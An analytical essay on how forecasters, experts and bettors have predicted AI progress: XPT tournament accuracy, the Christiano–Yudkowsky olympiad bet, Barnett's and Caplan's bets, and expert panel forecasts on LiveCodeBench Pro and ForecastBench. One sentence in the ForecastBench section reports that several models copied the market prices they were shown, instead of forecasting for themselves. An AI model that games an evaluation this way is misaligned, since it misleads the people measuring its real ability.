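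Persuasion made the forecasts worse on this question. Lukas Finnveden checked the tournament's full report and noted in a comment on Cotra and Piper's post that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up by less. He thought the experts' first numbers were already too low. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suspected groupthink among superforecasters, who may have learned to defer to one another because that usually works. This is a guess based on one question and some conversations, though the experts' downward shift is at least consistent with it.

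### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The AI results were quite different from those of the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, at about the 3rd percentile.

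Individual participants did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. This is less damning because many of the questions suited those methods, as the first section explained. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Even then, the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

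Forecasters also made large errors in the other direction. They expected green technology to advance much faster than it did:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

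Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60. As a ratio, the carbon-capture error is larger than any on the AI benchmarks, whose scores have a ceiling. The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain these results.

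### Are superforecasters poor at AI questions?

People who know only the AI figures often conclude that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI. The averages of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters seem to support this, but they should exclude the olympiad question, which asked for a date and so could enter the 2025 results only as a forecast that was too slow. The three benchmark questions had a fixed date and would have resolved whatever happened. On those, the experts gave the results an average probability of 30.0% and the superforecasters 12.2%.

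How bad is 12.2%? For a well-calibrated forecaster, the probability given to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100%. With three independent questions, the chance that three such probabilities add up to no more than *s*, where *s* is below 1, is *s*³/6. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.366, and

0.366³ / 6 ≈ 0.008

so a well-calibrated group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The experts' sum of 0.899 gives 12%, which is unremarkable.

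But the questions were no more independent than those in the Hypermind contest, since the same few language models tend to set the record on all three benchmarks. If the three questions were effectively one, a well-calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters about 12% of the time. The actual probability is somewhere between 1% and 12%. This is decent evidence that the superforecasters expected too little from language models in 2022, but poor evidence that they have a lasting weakness on AI. The comparison between groups has the same problem, because the experts did better on all four AI questions, but so would anyone who expected faster progress in language models.

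The climate questions suggest another explanation. Specialists expected more change than superforecasters in both fields. Change came quickly in AI and slowly in green technology, so the specialists were closer on AI and the superforecasters were closer on hydrogen and carbon capture. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters were generally more sceptical of fast progress. If they tended to expect little change in any field, that would explain both sets of results and the near-tie over all 38 questions, without their being especially bad at forecasting AI. Six questions are too few to establish this, but trusting specialists about technology because of the AI results would have led to worse forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

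If AI keeps progressing faster than most things superforecasters are used to predicting, this lean will keep making their AI forecasts less accurate unless they adjust for it.

### Does accuracy here show whose risk estimates to trust?

The two groups disagreed far more about long-term risks than about benchmarks. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

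| Median probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were closer on AI progress, but the tournament's results don't show that their 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

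That result has limits because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so a participant's score mainly reflects skill on other subjects. Scores based on so few questions also contain a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero and could hide a real link. Scoring participants on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four questions whose results tend to be correlated are too few to rank anyone by.

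The benchmark results also settle little for a more basic reason, which is that a high estimate of extinction risk requires believing both that very capable AI will arrive and that it would then kill nearly everyone. High scores on MATH are relevant to the first belief but hardly affect the arguments that tournament teams made against the second, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places or the likelihood that humans would defend themselves.

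In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% with it, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. These ratios are rough, because the survey used a slightly different wording for extinction and only about two dozen experts replied. Even so, most of the gap remained when both groups made the same assumption about timing. Superforecasters could therefore admit that they had underestimated the speed of AI progress and still reasonably hold an estimate well below the experts'.

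Some readers take reciprocal scoring as a reason to trust the lower risk estimates, since the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on that measure put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, a group of five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. It is doubtful that being able to predict one's peers' views makes someone better at estimating the risk of extinction. The 2025 scores don't support the argument either, because greater accuracy was not associated with lower estimates of risk.

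The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and one of them separates the groups on AI more clearly than the benchmarks did. The question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' penalty will be 6.6 bits and the experts' 3.5; otherwise both penalties will be close to zero. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

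## Public bets on olympiad gold and university exams

People who disagree about AI sometimes bet against each other in public. Several bets concern the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of the question that both groups in the 2022 tournament forecast least accurately. Others concern university exams or the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Bettors have to write down their terms, and some have published unusually frank accounts of why they lost.

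### Why the olympiad became a milestone

Each country sends up to six students to the olympiad. They work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The organisers set the gold threshold after the marking so that about one contestant in twelve wins gold, so the threshold is higher when the problems are easy. Four complete solutions, or 28 points, are enough in some years, but contestants needed 35 in 2025.

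Unlike MATH, the olympiad requires proofs, which judges check for gaps in the reasoning. The problems are also new each year, so a system built before the contest can't have memorised the solutions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of results and reactions, quotes an estimate by OpenAI's Alexander Wei that top human solvers need about one minute for a MATH problem and 100 minutes for an olympiad problem. Researchers had already made winning gold a formal target for AI in the IMO Grand Challenge, which gives no credit for partial solutions.

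### The wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study how to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, but they disagreed about how suddenly such AI would arrive. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress, with AI visibly speeding up the economy before it became powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thought the change could be abrupt, with few economic signs beforehand.

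In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question that would test their views against each other within a few years, and had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years at some point before the world ended, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. The olympiad was one of the few topics on which they disagreed and could expect an answer soon.

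Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet covered the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and the AI system had to exist before the contest it entered.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system reaches gold | 8% | at least 16% | Yes, July 2025 |
| An AI system solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast | No |

For the second event, they had to identify the hardest problem in advance. Christiano chose problem 6, which is usually the hardest, with problem 3 as a substitute if the problems covered certain combinations of subjects that might favour a machine.

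Christiano had competed in the olympiad in 2008. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. His final estimate of 8% was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts later gave, and over three times the superforecasters' 2.3%.

### Why the stake was one bit

The two men bet credibility, not money. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the other forecast as exactly 16%, so the log score from the first section gives the stakes:

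| | Christiano's penalty | Yudkowsky's penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | log₂(1/0.08) = 3.64 bits | log₂(1/0.16) = 2.64 bits | 1.00 in Yudkowsky's favour |
| No gold | log₂(1/0.92) = 0.12 bits | log₂(1/0.84) = 0.25 bits | 0.13 in Christiano's favour |

Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and lose about an eighth of a bit. These stakes are fair if the true chance of gold is about 11.6%. If the chance is higher, Yudkowsky's forecast would do better on average than Christiano's.

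One bit is a factor of two. An observer who initially trusted the two forecasters equally and followed the rule strictly would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, but would trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if no gold came. Christiano first put these figures in the main text. A commenter objected that neither man had spent long enough on the question to justify doubling anyone's weight, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and moved the passage to a footnote.

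He also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) from 25% to perhaps 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating olympiad gold as about twice as likely if such AI comes by 2040 than if it doesn't. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to overwhelming capability, from 30% to 50%.

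Christiano doubted, however, that the wager was a good test of the main disagreement. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a breakthrough there would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate. He gave bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than gold, and said that neither of the lower medals would change his mind.

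### The silver standard and the betting market

A reader of Christiano's post opened a market titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. It would resolve to "yes" if either bettor acknowledged that an AI system had succeeded by the end of 2025.

| Date | Price of "yes" | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 40% | One trader had pushed it down from 58% |
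| July 2024 | 69% | Google DeepMind announced a silver-standard result |
| Early 2025 | 85% | OpenAI had announced its o3 reasoning model |
| Later, before the 2025 olympiad | 45% | |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-level score |

The silver result came from a system built around AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It solved four of the six problems in 2024 and scored 28 points. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the system took longer than the contest allows, but it found the answers itself. On one problem it generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and tried to prove the few that remained.

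The 2024 result was not a win under Christiano's terms. In a 2025 comment on the market, he wrote that it roughly matched his expectation that AI systems would manage geometry, certain inequalities and equations, and the easiest problem of each day. He estimated that a system with those skills would reach gold in 10 to 20% of years.

The fall from 85% to 45% is harder to explain. Traders had argued over whether o3 could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 olympiad would count. He later added that a system would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and could not enter a hundred times and report its best attempt. Some traders worried that a company would ignore the time limit to get a higher score, and others that reasoning models still struggled to write rigorous proofs. No model did well at first on the US national olympiad held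 in March 2025. All of this could have lowered the price, but it doesn't establish why traders sold.

Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, had about $1 million in trades and counted a gold only if the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize fund, the AIMO Prize, confirmed it. Traders bought "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, which implies a 0.1% chance of "yes". Because of the confirmation rule, that price was a poor guide to AI's mathematical ability.

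### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold threshold of 35 exactly, by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Both used large language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The two results differ in how well outsiders could check them:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Graders | Three former olympiad medallists, who had to agree unanimously | The olympiad's official coordinators |
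| Preparation | General-purpose training methods, by its own account | Extra training on proofs, plus a set of past solutions and general hints |

The olympiad's president confirmed Google DeepMind's score. OpenAI published its proofs, so others could check them for errors, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the conditions under which the model had worked. A third company, Harmonic, also solved five problems, with a system that wrote formal proofs.

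The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with one another or with students' results. He imagined a team leader who lets six contestants work together, submits only their best solution and quietly withdraws if they find none. Such a team might win gold even if none of its members could reliably earn bronze alone. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method was not disclosed in advance.

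Christiano's terms ruled out selective reporting of whole attempts and changes to the system after its developers had seen the questions, but they limited only time, not computing power. A company could run many lines of reasoning in parallel, which no student can do. This doesn't affect who won the bet, but it makes the result a poor measure of how efficiently AI does mathematics.

### Who won the wager, and by how much

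Christiano confirmed that an AI system had reached gold, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes", so Yudkowsky won his one bit about 44 months after the original exchange. Neither man named a median date, so the wager can't be used to calculate how far ahead of forecast the result came.

No system solved problem 6, so Christiano's other forecast held. He got little credit for it because Yudkowsky had not offered a competing probability. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as a full success, but by less. Ajeya Cotra later included the hardest olympiad problem among her forecasts for 2026.

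The 2025 problems happened to suit AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 5 is very easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is brutal. The five problems the AI systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the new systems were more reliable, since they produced five complete proofs with a single submission each, but showed no clearly new ability.

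On a more typical paper, a system that could solve only the easy and medium problems would score 28 and win gold only if the threshold were low. The 2025 systems may have been capable of more, but the sixth problem was too hard to test this. At least one reader of the original post, a former silver medallist who had also served on the jury of a comparable contest, anticipated this in 2022, arguing that gold was much easier for a machine than the hardest problem. In 2015, for example, the five easiest problems were mostly of types that suit specialised programs, so a system might have scored 35 without coming close to solving the hardest.

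Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his error partly to overestimating the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, and partly to wanting to stay consistent with his first answer, which kept his final figure down. Yudkowsky had picked the topic because he thought Christiano's first answer was far too low, so Christiano was more likely to be wrong on it than on a topic chosen at random.

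### How other forecasters did on olympiad gold

Most people expected to wait longer than Yudkowsky's opponent might suggest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold medal:

| Forecast made | Median year | Elapsed time to July 2025 | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 4 years | 18 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 3 years | 4 years |
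| July 2023 | 2028 | 2 years | 3 years |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 year | 1 year |

The largest correction came between July 2021 and July 2022, when the median moved forward by 14 years. Minerva's score on MATH was published at the end of that period, but the series doesn't show why people changed their forecasts.

Some individuals expected gold much earlier than these medians. In early 2023 an author on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong bet $500 at even odds that AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, took the other side. Accepting even odds implies that the author put the probability above 50%, while the crowd did not expect gold before 2028. The terms followed a similar Metaculus question but allowed systems that their developers kept private. After the silver result in July 2024 the author considered victory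 very likely, and the gold scores came before the deadline.

Wei's recollection of his own forecast is a small piece of evidence for Steinhardt's claim that machine-learning researchers would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, was one of Steinhardt's doctoral students in 2021. He recalled predicting a MATH score of 30% by July 2025, compared with the contest's 52%, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

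### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly exaggerated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and three to one in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

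Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one. In a retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones and found fault with nearly all of his own choices:

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
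| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing power was doubling every six months and would soon get there |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
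| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla cars that make under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was too low |

He began to change his mind about MATH after Minerva. Until then he had not looked at the problems, and had relied on descriptions of them as hard competition problems. Many turned out to be simple evaluations that existing software could do. He also realised that a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model, had set the previous record.

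After Minerva, Barnett put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at 50% and the 2030 bet at 25%. At the odds he had offered, he could expect only to break even on each. He conceded both on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eleven months after making the offer. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023.

Both concessions were based on forecasts of how the bets would end. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that AI had reached even two of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged above 80% on MMLU, for example, but the condition applied to each subject separately. Barnett conceded because he thought he would very likely lose and that any win would rest on a technicality. Helm-Burger accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if events turned out differently.

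AI systems later passed 90% on MATH, and the olympiad gold of July 2025 met a second condition of the bet before the earlier deadline. No system had met the dishwashing or driving milestones three years after the bet was offered. Barnett and Besiroglu were therefore wrong mainly about tests that a system can take on a computer, but they had included enough of these to lose the bet on those alone.

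Barnett also denied that benchmarks had much to do with when AI would transform the world. His median date for AI that could do very well in university exams moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his median for AI that radically changes human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, war and other obstacles to cause long delays between the two milestones.

### Caplan's economics exams

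By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had won all his bets over nearly two decades, had given ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and he saw little reason to expect AI to be an exception.

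Barnett bet Caplan $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett would choose the AI system, which would have one attempt at each exam, and Caplan would grade it like a student. Barnett paid his stake in advance and could appeal to another economist if he thought an exam or its grading was unfair.

GPT-4 came out in March, and a reader gave it the same labour economics exam. About two months after the bet, it scored 73, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) admitted that he had expected a C that year, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

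GPT-4 scored 20 out of 20 on two questions about what particular authors had argued, but only 21 out of 40 on the other four short questions, which required economic reasoning. Its answers missed, for instance, that requiring mechanics to be licensed, without improving their work, reduces the supply of mechanics and so raises their wages. An A required only 60 points, so consistently sound economics wasn't necessary to earn one.

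Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers, which he had published on his blog. Friends with technical knowledge told him this was unlikely, but he tested GPT-4 on a new exam anyway. Caplan (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. This largely rules out prior exposure to the answers as the explanation, at least for his style of question.

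Two As did not settle the bet, which required five out of six. Caplan refused to concede in March. He gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck and said inflation was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. His odds give a rough measure of how much he had changed his mind. If each exam has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five in six is 7/64, or 11%. For Barnett's chance to be 85 to 90%, as Caplan now thought, each exam must have about a 90% chance of an A. One exam had therefore moved Caplan from expecting Barnett to lose to expecting him to win.

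Before GPT-4 came out, one reader had criticised Caplan's method, arguing that somebody who applies a 95% failure rate to every new technology will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious. Caplan's rule may well be accurate on average, but it gives no way to identify the exceptions, and his only evidence that AI was not one was a single model's D grade.

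### What a bet adds to a survey

Surveys seldom record why people chose their forecasts or how they reacted when they were wrong. Barnett explained which facts he had failed to check, and Christiano had stated in advance how much a loss should change his views, so their errors are more instructive than a survey median that turned out too low. Negotiating a bet can also show two people that they disagree less than they thought. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length about the future of AI but struggled to find one near-term event to which they gave clearly different probabilities.

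The odds of a bet, however, show only the minimum chance of winning that would make it worthwhile for the bettor. Barnett bet that AI would not reach the milestones by 2030, but said soon afterwards that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing. The bet was still worth taking because he would win three times his stake, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

A refusal to bet is even less informative. Barnett and Besiroglu found few takers, but that was weak evidence that believers in short timelines were insincere. Commenters pointed out that the original post had put the chance of danger at only 30%, while the 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that AI would reach two milestones. Helm-Burger also had to tie up $1,500 for nearly eight years to win $500, a return of under 4% a year, and people who expect a catastrophe have little use for money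 afterwards. Manifold had a milder version of the problem, as the trader who pushed the olympiad price down in 2022 complained that the long wait would lock up his play money.

A single result can't show whether Christiano's 8% was a bad forecast or an unlucky one, which is the main weakness of a bet. If the right figure was 16%, a forecaster who said 16% would gain an average of only 0.05 bits per bet over one who said 8%. At that rate, it would take nearly 90 independent bets of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster.

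The other bets don't help much in finding that number, because the people who expected slow progress were all betting against the same rapid improvement in language models. They lost the olympiad and short-timelines bets, and Caplan soon expected to lose his. The short-timelines bet included Christiano's olympiad terms as one of its conditions, so a single result in July 2025 counted against the slow-progress side in both.

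## Expert panel forecasts of competition programming and of AI forecasting skill

The Forecasting Research Institute asks hundreds of people the same questions in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An AI system reached the experts' 2030 forecast on one question, about very hard programming problems, within weeks. Another question is when AI will forecast world events better than superforecasters do, and the institute and a leading forecasting company disagree about how close AI has come.

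### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues set up the panel because public arguments about AI seldom produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Of its 339 experts, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors. Only 20 of the industry members (6% of the whole panel) work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

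The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers it reweights to match the national population. It runs the survey in monthly rounds, called waves, and plans to continue until 2028. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, so readers can later see why a group went wrong.

In the first three waves, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress. The institute also compared the four kinds of expert with one another and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Including economists therefore doesn't explain a poor median. Only twenty of the experts worked at the leading companies, too few to show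 whether staff there forecast differently from everyone else.

Some of the panel's questions have no outside source to settle them, so participants predict what share of the panel will pick each answer. In one, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected. Public leaderboards settle the two questions below.

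### What LiveCodeBench Pro tests

In competition programming, contestants write short programs to solve puzzle-like problems, and a judge runs each program on test cases. LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from the contest site Codeforces and from the two most prestigious contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams. It regularly adds new problems so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

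The benchmark has three tiers, based on the numerical ratings that contest sites give to problems. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* describes them:

| Tier | Rating | What a solver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 2000 | Standard techniques; about 15 minutes for a world-class contestant |
| Medium | 2000 to 3000 | Several algorithms combined with mathematical reasoning |
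| Hard | Above 3000 | Deep insight that 99.9% of contestants lack |

When the benchmark was published in 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. Former olympiad medallists reviewed the failed programs line by line. Models did well on problems that mostly required careful implementation of known methods, and badly on those that needed an unusual idea or had many special cases.

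Forecasters can extrapolate very little from a score of zero, because a system that is years away from solving such problems gets the same score as one that narrowly missed several of them. The forecasters who predicted MATH scores in 2021 had a similar difficulty, when the record score was 6.9%.

### The 2030 forecast and GPT-5.2

In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard tier. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

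That quarter's hard tier had only 15 problems. A reader's comment under the institute's post adds that the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each, which makes the forecasts easier to picture:

| | Score | Problems out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model when the panel was asked | 7% | 1 |
| Median expert, 2026 | 14% | about 2 |
| Median expert, end of 2030 | 33% | 5 |
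| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 5 |

The experts expected the record to rise by one problem in a year and by four in five years. It rose by four within weeks of the forecast, nearly five years earlier than they expected. The difference between those two periods is larger than for any of the olympiad forecasts.

The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it also noted how much the participants disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters had given a median of at least 60% for 2030, so a score of 33% should not have shocked them. The institute's summary doesn't give the probability that participants put on a score this high in 2026, so the forecasts' log score can't be calculated from it.

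### How much five problems can show

GPT-5.2's 33% score is based on 15 problems, and its score on a very large number of equally hard problems might be quite different. The usual method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%.

A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. The result is therefore decent evidence that GPT-5.2 was better than the experts expected the best model of 2026 to be. But its true solve rate could easily be 20%, so the result is poor evidence that it had reached the ability they expected in 2030.

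The reader also pointed out that the four earlier models had not all solved the same problem. Together they had solved three, or 20%. If GPT-5.2's five included those three, only two were new for AI. Although this makes the jump look smaller, the experts' forecast looks worse, because their median for 2026 was below the combined score of models that already existed. A developer who ran several of those models and tested their programs might have beaten the forecast without any new model. Similarly, in 2022, an existing OpenAI model could already beat the MATH forecast before anyone had published its score.

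The scoring rule also favoured a high result. The problem sets change every quarter, but the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33% even if later models score lower on a harder set. In effect, the outcome is the best score on any set. A system that solves 20% of hard problems on average and attempts four quarterly sets of 15 has a 16% chance of getting at least five right on a single set, and a 51% chance of doing so on at least one of the four. With several companies competing, the chance is higher still. Forecasters who considered only how good the best model would be, and ignored how much scores vary on small sets, would have predicted too low a score.

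None of this changes how the forecast should be judged, because the participants were predicting a score and that score has been reached. The final figure for 2026 cannot be lower than 33%.

### The programming contests of 2025

The participants could also have looked at the contests that supply some of the problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an AI model trained for such tasks, reports that the IOI gives gold to about one contestant in twelve, as the mathematical olympiad does, while the ICPC World Finals give it to only four teams. OpenAI announced a gold-level score at the IOI in August 2025. In September, two months before the panel's fourth wave opened, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the ICPC finals.

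Nobody seems to have scored a dated forecast of either result, so the contests count as neither misses nor successes. They did give the experts public evidence of much stronger systems than those on the leaderboard. A company can enter a contest with an unreleased model and a great deal of computing power, whereas the benchmark's headline score comes from one attempt per problem. Experts who knew this still had to guess how soon models that anyone could test would match the private systems.

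### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

The panel's other early result concerns AI forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems estimate the probability of future events. A model can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, for example whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month or whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, for example whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The two kinds count equally towards the overall score.

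The human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event 70%, Clara gives it 80%, and it happens:

- Clara's Brier score: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- Market's Brier score: (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09
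- Clara's adjusted score: 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05

Lower scores are better, so Clara has beaten the market. If the event had not happened, she would have scored 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25. The best models had been improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would close the 0.02 gap in about 15 months. From their trend line, the researchers projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

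The institute cautioned, in interpreting the trend, that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close and that superforecasters might themselves improve by using AI. It had also found that several models copied the market prices it had shown them. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

### Forecasts of when AI would pull ahead

Bastani and colleagues wrote partly to settle a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. On a podcast, Silver had predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Cowen had said one to two years. The panel answered a similar question in its fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026.

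| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2025 | AI matches top forecasters | about 2035 to 2040 |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | AI matches top forecasters | about 2026 to 2027 |
| The institute's trend line | October 2025 | Parity on ForecastBench | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, median | early 2026 | AI beats the superforecasters' baseline | 2028 |
| Experts, median | early 2026 | AI beats the superforecasters' baseline | 2030 |
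| Public, median | early 2026 | AI beats the superforecasters' baseline | 2033 |

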